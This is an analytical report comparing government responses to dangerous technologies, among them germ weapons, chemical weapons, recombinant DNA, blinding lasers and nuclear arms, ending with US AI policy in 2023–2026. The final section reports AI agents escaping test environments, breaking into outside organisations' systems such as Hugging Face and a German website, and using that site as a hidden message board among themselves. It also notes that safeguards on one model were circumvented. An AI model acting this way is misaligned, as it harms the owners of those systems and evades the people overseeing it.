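Inspection would have been difficult anyway. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a government with a few vials and a suitable factory can make a new stock when it wants one, so inspectors might find no arsenal. The United States could accept this more easily because it had already given up its own weapons and did not think it needed them to deter Soviet ones.

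At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a germ weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

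Soviet scientists wanted to use genetic engineering to defeat vaccines and antibiotics. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a project called Hunter, which tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that the antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. In 1990 the stockpiles still held ordinary strains. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the site.

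### How American restraint fed suspicion

Nixon kept his word, but Soviet officials had no way to confirm it. An empty factory might mean the work had stopped or had moved. The convention also allowed research on defences, which can involve growing dangerous germs and studying how an enemy might spread them. A defensive programme could therefore look much like the early stages of a weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement.

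From 1965 the FBI and the US Army also fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to pass on the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

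It is unclear how much harm this did. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, and the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book suggests it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee papers he had seen do not mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The Soviet programme was already more than forty years old when that decision was made. Soviet disbelief probably made the programme easier to justify, but a more honest American policy might not have ended it.

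A Soviet laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he kept the officials who ran it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

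Money worked better than diplomacy at the civilian sites. American and European programmes paid to convert the sites to ordinary research and commercial work, which gave foreigners access and some assurance about what the staff were doing.

The convention's complaint procedures are also open to abuse. *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* describes how Russia, after invading Ukraine in 2022, used them to accuse the United States of supporting weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories, an accusation the paper treats as false. When the Security Council voted on an investigation, only Russia and China supported it.

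### The pause in genetic engineering

While Soviet officials were planning to use new genetic techniques in weapons, some of the biologists who had invented those techniques were becoming alarmed. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. He planned to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step.

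By the summer of 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself.

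Biologists observed the pause, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975. Physicists had tried to keep fission secret in 1939 but failed when one French team refused to join them. Berg's group had an easier task because nobody expected a war, the pause was short, and most other research could continue. The group's leaders were also giving up experiments of their own, which made it harder to accuse them of holding back competitors.

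About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. Roughly 90 were American and the others came from twelve countries. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped. On the third evening, lawyers warned the audience about lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

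Berg's committee stayed up that night to write a statement. It proposed that work resume with safeguards suited to the risk, but that some experiments remain on hold. Only four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the original call for a pause. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

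### From a pause to guidelines

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and required weakened organisms for riskier work. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but private companies, which had no NIH grants, could choose whether to follow them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approvals, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. Congress considered bills that would have covered private companies too, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

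Few people outside biology had any say at Asilomar. Berg chose the final list of guests, which included some lawyers and officials. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, complained that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. A group called Science for the People, whose signatories included biologists, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public could take part, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The city then passed its own rules, which also applied to companies.

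Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have a united scientific community. The pause was a public promise by scientists who published their work, and it included no way to check secret laboratories.

NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978, then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. In 1977 experts had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. None of the feared accidents had happened, and the rules had probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

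The guidelines mostly held, but they are hard to credit with preventing a disaster, because the science now suggests one was unlikely. Asilomar is better evidence about what makes a pause possible. Only a few hundred people could do the work, most American laboratories depended on the same funder, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Vermeer thinks a similar approach might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. However, most money for AI development comes from private companies, so a government could not enforce guidelines by withholding funding, as the NIH did, and would have to find something else to withhold.

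### Chemical weapons before inspections

Governments banned the use of chemical weapons long before they agreed to destroy them. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use these weapons first, and continued its weapons programmes. Other powers also reserved the right to retaliate. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

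The threat of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint in using poison gas. Germany and the Allies both had large stocks of it in the Second World War, and neither used it on European battlefields. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. In each case, the victims had little or no ability to retaliate with gas.

Chemical weapons were useful mainly against unprotected soldiers and civilians, because troops with masks and protective suits could usually survive an attack, although the equipment slowed them down. The United States still thought the weapons worth having in 1987, when it began making them again after 18 years. It also wanted to keep 2% of its stock after a treaty banning them took effect, until every country with such weapons had joined. President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand in 1991, after Iraq's attacks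 had made the spread of chemical weapons look like a greater danger than giving them up.

### Destruction under inspection

Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify compliance. Governments must declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors watch as these are destroyed. Civilian companies must also declare certain dual-use chemicals and admit inspectors to their plants. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty, partly because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas.

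Chemical weapons are easier for inspectors to find than biological weapons, because an army needs hundreds or thousands of tons of chemical agent to fight a war, while germs can be regrown from a vial. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

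The United States once held more than 30,000 tonnes of chemical agents, according to The Vibes' *US completes destruction of its remaining chemical weapons* (2023). Workers in Kentucky destroyed its last rocket, filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023, more than a decade after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that day that no declared stocks remained anywhere. According to the US Department of Defense, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

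The destruction covered only declared stockpiles. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists four countries outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Members have also cheated. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of an American attack, after rockets filled with sarin had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its forces had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. In 2018 a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in England and killed a local woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

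These attacks broke the ban, but they were much smaller than Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, and the largest arsenals no longer exist. Inspectors are good at confirming that a government has destroyed the weapons it declares, but they are much less able to find hidden ones.

### Blinding lasers

In the 1970s, Sweden began to warn about lasers that could blind soldiers, but for years hardly anyone was interested. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck worked, held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC collected evidence about how disabling sudden blindness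 is, and warned that small, portable lasers would spread quickly.

In January 1995, governments discussed adding a ban on blinding lasers to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons, and only the American delegation opposed any ban. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a laser for sale with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. These two products made it hard to dismiss the threat as distant. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress asked for a change of policy.

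On 31 August the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle laser, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the armed forces would not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. On 5 October the army received orders to stop the rifle programme, and on 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted the ban.

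The ban covers only the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind the unaided eye permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if these uses sometimes blind people. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a memorandum for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, credits this limited scope with winning over many of the major military powers. Ten countries also wanted to ban production. Four others objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, so the final text requires no inspections.

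Mines Action Canada wrote that nobody had used blinding lasers in any conflict, but some reports since 1995 complicate that claim. According to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*, American intelligence officials suspected that North Korea had aimed a Chinese-made laser at two American helicopters in 2003. Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* cited a 2015 report in a Chinese military newspaper that the country was updating its "blinding laser weapons", although some of these could also disable night-vision equipment. Drollette (2014), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described British and American troops using lasers to dazzle people temporarily. A beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can cause permanent damage at 50. Still, the large numbers of blinded soldiers that the ICRC feared have not appeared.

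### Whether states gave up only what they could spare

A sceptic can explain much of this without crediting treaties. Nixon had nuclear weapons, so he did not need biological ones. Modern armies had gas masks and more effective weapons than gas. William Arkin, who supported the laser ban, called the military benefit of blinding lasers "minor—and redundant". The drafters also protected what armies wanted most, such as research on defences against biological weapons and lasers that guide bombs.

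But it is easy to say in hindsight that a government could spare a weapon it gave up. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and it expanded its germ programme just as the United States was destroying its stocks. Germ weapons seemed dispensable to Washington but valuable to Moscow, so their military usefulness cannot explain both decisions. Officials can also change their minds about what they need. The Pentagon was buying laser rifles the day before it renounced them, and Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press and the ICRC with prompting the review that preceded the decision.

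South Korea is an even harder case for the sceptic to explain. It destroyed its chemical weapons by 2008, although North Korea had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and kept a stock that the South Korean government estimated at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. South Korea therefore gave up the ability to retaliate in kind against a hostile neighbour. It could take that risk partly because American troops were stationed on its territory and the United States had promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

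## What decides whether alarm leads to limits or to military programmes?

South Korea gave up its chemical weapons while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, though both countries had nuclear protection. Political scientists have several explanations for why alarmed governments act differently. Most are compatible with one another, but each is hard to reconcile with at least one case.

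### What a state loses by holding back

Jervis gives most weight to the harm a state would suffer if it were caught behind a rival, and some states are more exposed to this harm than others. A state that could survive it can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not must arm at the first ambiguous sign of danger, which alarms the rival in turn. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because the sea protected it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared revolution, so it claimed a right to supervise the governments of smaller Italian states.

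Technology affects whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and states can't tell the weapons apart, because even a peaceful state then has reason to strike first. European leaders before 1914 thought they were in roughly this situation. Jervis thinks they misunderstood the technology, and that strong defences could have made both Germany and France safe.

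His account fits the timing of the nuclear treaties, which the superpowers accepted only after each could expect to retaliate if attacked. It also fits South Korea, which the United States had promised to protect.

The 1970s are harder to explain. Jervis points out that missiles on submarines cannot find and destroy the other side's submarines, so a state that relies on them has no need to match its rival's missiles. Both superpowers had such submarines, yet both added warheads quickly. He considers two possible reasons, that officials treated numbers as a sign of resolve or that they wanted enough weapons to fight a limited nuclear war. Both reasons depend on what officials believed, which a simple game leaves out. In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis later criticised this kind of theory for taking preferences as given and neglecting how they form and change.

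Officials also find it hard to imagine that their own weapons frighten anyone. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any country feeling threatened by the new NATO alliance should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that reasons this way will mistake a rival's fear for proof of bad intentions.

### Inspectors who see too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse inspections because inspectors who can detect cheating also learn other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak an army is. On this account, fear of cheating can prevent agreements even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race and a country could in principle let them go anywhere.

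In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it, and an agreement can work only if the level of monitoring falls between a minimum and a maximum. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that the first state would expect to lose by cheating. This minimum is higher if the weapon is quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If the minimum is above this maximum, no agreement can work, even though both states would be better off with one. The states avoid this problem if spies and satellites can provide the minimum without inspectors.

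Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their clearest example. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

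Between the world wars, the same problem arose for armies and air forces but not for navies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. But civilian factories could soon produce bombers, and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have shown how low its military stocks were, which its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers never agreed to limit their air or land forces.

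Better-designed inspections can sometimes check compliance while revealing less about permitted weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed more limited visits. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish two missiles that looked identical from outside.

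The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit this theory well. Nobody could reliably detect a secret germ programme, and the convention provided no inspectors, yet governments signed it. However, the theory leaves out states that would not arm even without an agreement, such as the United States under Nixon. The Soviet Union did want the weapons, and it cheated after signing. The theory may therefore be better at predicting whether an agreement will hold than whether governments will sign one.

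### Telling weapons from ordinary goods

Inspectors' work is harder when a weapon resembles a civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), point out that nearly all military technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They consider how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

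Warships are easy to recognise, but navies and merchants use ships for so many purposes that an inspector in a shipyard could learn a great deal. The naval treaties therefore relied on spies. By contrast, inspectors have to go inside a nuclear plant to learn what it is for, but nuclear plants are isolated enough that a visitor learns little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors working for the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

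The prospects for limits are worst in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is in use almost everywhere. Space technology moved into this zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and armed forces and companies were coming to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find a good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Later talks also failed.

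To avoid choosing only convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 episodes. By their own assessment, 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Some of the supporting episodes were easy tests of the theory. For example, they count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although probably few governments wanted one. The moderate case is again the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement in the dead zone.

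This explanation is also hard to separate from the previous one. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile numbers, but the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. In 1972 they agreed to limit launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. The Soviet Union had earlier used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and missiles, but by the early 1970s its space rockets and missiles looked quite different. Both changes happened within a few years, and one agreement is not enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

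### Who declares an emergency

These theories assume that a government already knows what threatens it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, examine how something comes to count as a threat. Someone with authority declares that it endangers the survival of the state, or of something else people value. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency spending. Buzan and his colleagues call this securitisation. They are wary of it and generally prefer to return issues to ordinary debate.

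The declaration can succeed even if the threat is imaginary or the speaker does not believe in it, so the theory fits the missile gap and DARPA's use of Japan's Fifth Generation project. It also explains why the education act that followed Sputnik had "defense" in its title.

Securitisation theory is less helpful for predicting which exceptional measures a government will take. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was an exceptional measure that both imposed restrictions and provided the basis for a weapons programme. Biologists secured a pause on some genetic experiments in 1974 by citing laboratory safety, without declaring a threat to the nation. The theory is also hard to test unless researchers can measure whether an audience accepted a claim separately from what the government did next. Otherwise, any large programme would seem to be proof that the audience was convinced.

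### Agencies, companies and the public

One view is that a government's response to an alarm depends on who gains from it. Agencies protect their budgets and secrets, companies want to sell their products, and voters may punish politicians for harm they can see. General Groves used secrecy to win arguments about the bomb, and computer makers lobbied for looser export limits. Companies can also favour restraint. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Vaynman and Volpe note that industry also pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

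Coe and Vaynman think scholars have exaggerated the importance of domestic politics, because hawks would have less to object to if inspections were thorough. But in their own account of the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet leadership dropped its objections to inspections because it came to believe that its military opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Vaynman has since given such political changes a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

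One agreement can also attract people with different aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. It argues that Nixon's negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty combined all three.

Public pressure does not always favour limits. Fear of fallout helped bring about the test ban, but after Sputnik the public and Congress wanted more missiles. Accidents that the public cannot see may have less effect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War, when technical faults made officials fear a nuclear attack, made governments much more open to arms control.

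### An illustration: how a shared danger changes the choice

A simple game with invented numbers shows how hazard alarm and rival alarm interact. Two states each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Let *h* be the harm that both suffer if either builds it, for example from an accident that spreads across borders.

- If both show restraint, each gets 3.
- If only one builds, it gets 5 − *h* and the other gets −2 − *h*.
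- If both build, each gets 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each state does better by building whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival builds. When *h* is above 2, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Building against a rival that holds back is then worth less than 3, so neither state wants to build first.

But mutual building is also stable, however large *h* is. If the rival builds, the harm occurs anyway, and a state that holds back also falls behind. A government can therefore have good reason to build a technology that it greatly fears.

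Suppose the rival shows restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* − (2 + *h*)(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth (5 − *h*)*p* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*). Restraint is better if *p* is greater than 3/(1 + *h*), so a state must be more than 75% sure that its rival will show restraint when *h* is 3, and more than 50% sure when *h* is 5. Alarm about the hazard makes restraint possible, and a state is likely to choose it if it is also assured that its rival will do the same.

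As in the earlier Stag Hunt, fear of being left behind raises the confidence a state needs to cooperate, and inspections that give early warning lower it. Jervis suggests that states can also reduce the risk by dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks much more.

Limits require both states to fear the hazard. If one government thinks there is no hazard (*h* = 0), it will build regardless, and its rival should expect this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a broader objection, close to Colin Gray's, that hostile opponents will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The Soviet germ weapons programme fits this objection. But a state's view of what is critical can change, as Soviet views on missile defence did before 1972.

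The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If building exposed the second builder to more than 3 points of added harm, it would do better to hold back even if its rival went ahead. Matthew Meselson made this kind of argument against American germ weapons.

### The lessons Allen and Chan drew

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan drew five practical lessons from a comparison of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for the head of the American intelligence agencies' research office.

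Their first lesson was that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies, as they did early in the nuclear age. Their second was that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but that governments can manage them. They thought preventing wider military use of AI was probably impossible, and recommended the more modest aim of making that use safe.

The third lesson was that governments must both promote and restrain commerce. After the Second World War, Britain sold Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for the fighters that American pilots later faced in Korea. Fourth, Allen and Chan found that safety improved when governments made a formal organisation responsible for it and gave that organisation enough money, skilled people and authority. Their last lesson was that a country's interests change with the technology. The United States developed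 germ weapons aggressively, but turned to restraint as they became cheaper and simpler for others to make.

The fourth lesson needs qualifying, because the Atomic Energy Commission had money and authority but still neglected some safety questions while it was also promoting nuclear power. The second lesson relies partly on the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. Allen and Chan treat the ban as restraint that states quickly abandoned, but it had a five-year limit from the start. Another of their cases, germ weapons, also shows that a major power sometimes gives up a whole class of weapons.

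### The cases side by side

Each delay in the table starts from an event that alarmed people with the power to act. The domestic rules and military programmes are American, except those for poison gas. International limits are dated by the year they took effect.

| Case and trigger | Main alarm | Military programme | Domestic rule | International limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas (first large attack, 1915) | Both | Within months | No clear date | 13 years for use, 82 for possession |
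| Aircraft (report of Europe's lead, 1914) | Rival | About 1 year | 12 years | None that applied in a war |
| Atomic bomb (Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, 1939) | Rival | 2 to 3 years | 7 years | 24 years |
| Hydrogen bomb (Soviet atomic test, 1949) | Rival | 5 months | None new | 14 years |
| Fallout (Bikini test, 1954) | Hazard | Already running | None on testing | 9½ years |
| Satellites and missiles (Sputnik, 1957) | Rival | 4 months | None | 10 years |
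| Missile defence (McNamara's warning to Kosygin, 1967) | Risk of war | Already running | None | 5 years |
| Germ weapons (review requested, 1969) | Mixed | Already running | 7 months, by presidential order | 6 years |
| Genetic engineering (scientists' conference, 1973) | Hazard | None in response | 3 years, for federally funded work | None |
| Japanese computing (Fifth Generation, 1982) | Rival | Under 2 years | None | None |
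| Blinding lasers (Red Cross conference, 1986) | Hazard | Running by 1995 | 9 years, by Pentagon policy | 12 years |

All five alarms about a rival led to a military programme within about three years, and none led to an international limit in less than ten. This is unsurprising, because a government can start spending without anyone else's consent. Alarm about a hazard did not lead to quick treaties either. It more often led governments to restrict work already under way.

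These figures depend heavily on the choice of trigger. The ban on blinding lasers took 12 years to come into force if we count from the Red Cross conference, but governments adopted it within months of the Chinese company's sales leaflet in 1995. The rows are also not independent. Three of them have the 1963 test ban as their first international limit, and the Soviet test that began the hydrogen bomb argument was a response to the American bomb. The table also leaves out how long limits lasted. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

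Eleven cases are too few to choose between five explanations, especially when most of the evidence comes from one country. The cases are also famous, and a technology is more likely to become famous if it leads to a huge programme or a treaty. Alarms that faded, and weapons that officials considered and quietly dropped, are much harder to find. The sample would also exclude any arms race that ended in nuclear war, since few people would have survived to study it.

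Larger studies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Coe and Vaynman examine rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but there are only a few of them. Vaynman and Volpe cover many more technologies, but only those that states turned into weapons, which leaves out any that alarmed officials but never became weapons. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies that worried officials, drawn up before anyone looked at what governments did about them.

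## Has alarm about AI produced binding rules in the United States?

Nobody yet knows whether AI will lead to a treaty, a huge state programme or neither, so it avoids one problem with the older cases, whose outcomes are known. Since 2022 the federal government has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, with legal penalties for companies that break the rules. But as of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and most of what presidents have done about the hazards has been either voluntary for the companies or short-lived.

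### The warnings of 2023 and Biden's order

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The statement was almost purely hazard alarm, since it did not mention any rival. At least one company, OpenAI, also openly favoured licences for powerful models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

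President Joe Biden's administration began by seeking promises from companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House they would have outside experts test their models before release. Eight more, including the chip maker Nvidia, made similar commitments in September.

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part imposed a duty on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Probably no model had crossed that threshold when he signed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how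 they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run a copy).

The companies had to report their test results to the government, but they did not need its permission to release a model, even if the tests went badly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule setting a schedule for regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

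President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He had promised to do so during the campaign, arguing that the order held back innovation. An executive order lets a president respond to alarm quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly because neither step requires a vote in Congress.

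### Executive Order 14409

Officials' attitudes changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that the Trump administration had spent the previous months dismissing worries about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the voluntary testing arrangement described at the start.

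The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. They had to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that standard. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and can help choose those partners. This is meant to give organisations such as power companies time to repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access.

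Developers can decline all of this. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but the clause does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws.

The tests also measure only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not be "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well or badly on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

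Other parts of the order are binding, but only on the government. They direct agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### An export order against one company

The same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without needing a new law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The Biden administration had written a general rule on weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

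Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. It is unclear what those concerns were. Mills reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the department never explained itself and that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

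If Mills is right, the restriction was a safety rule in the form of an export control, but if the real reason was the dispute with the Pentagon, it is poor evidence that officials were alarmed about hazards or rivals. Either way, officials restricted a frontier model for part of a month without publishing a standard that other companies could follow.

### AI agents outside their test environments

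The incidents that followed had less to do with rivals. In 2026 several developers disclosed that the closed environments used to test AI agents had failed to keep the agents' mistakes away from outside computers. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In May, other OpenAI agents had broken into a German website and used it as a message board for one another.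 OpenAI officials knew about the German break-in for weeks before Reuters reported it in September.

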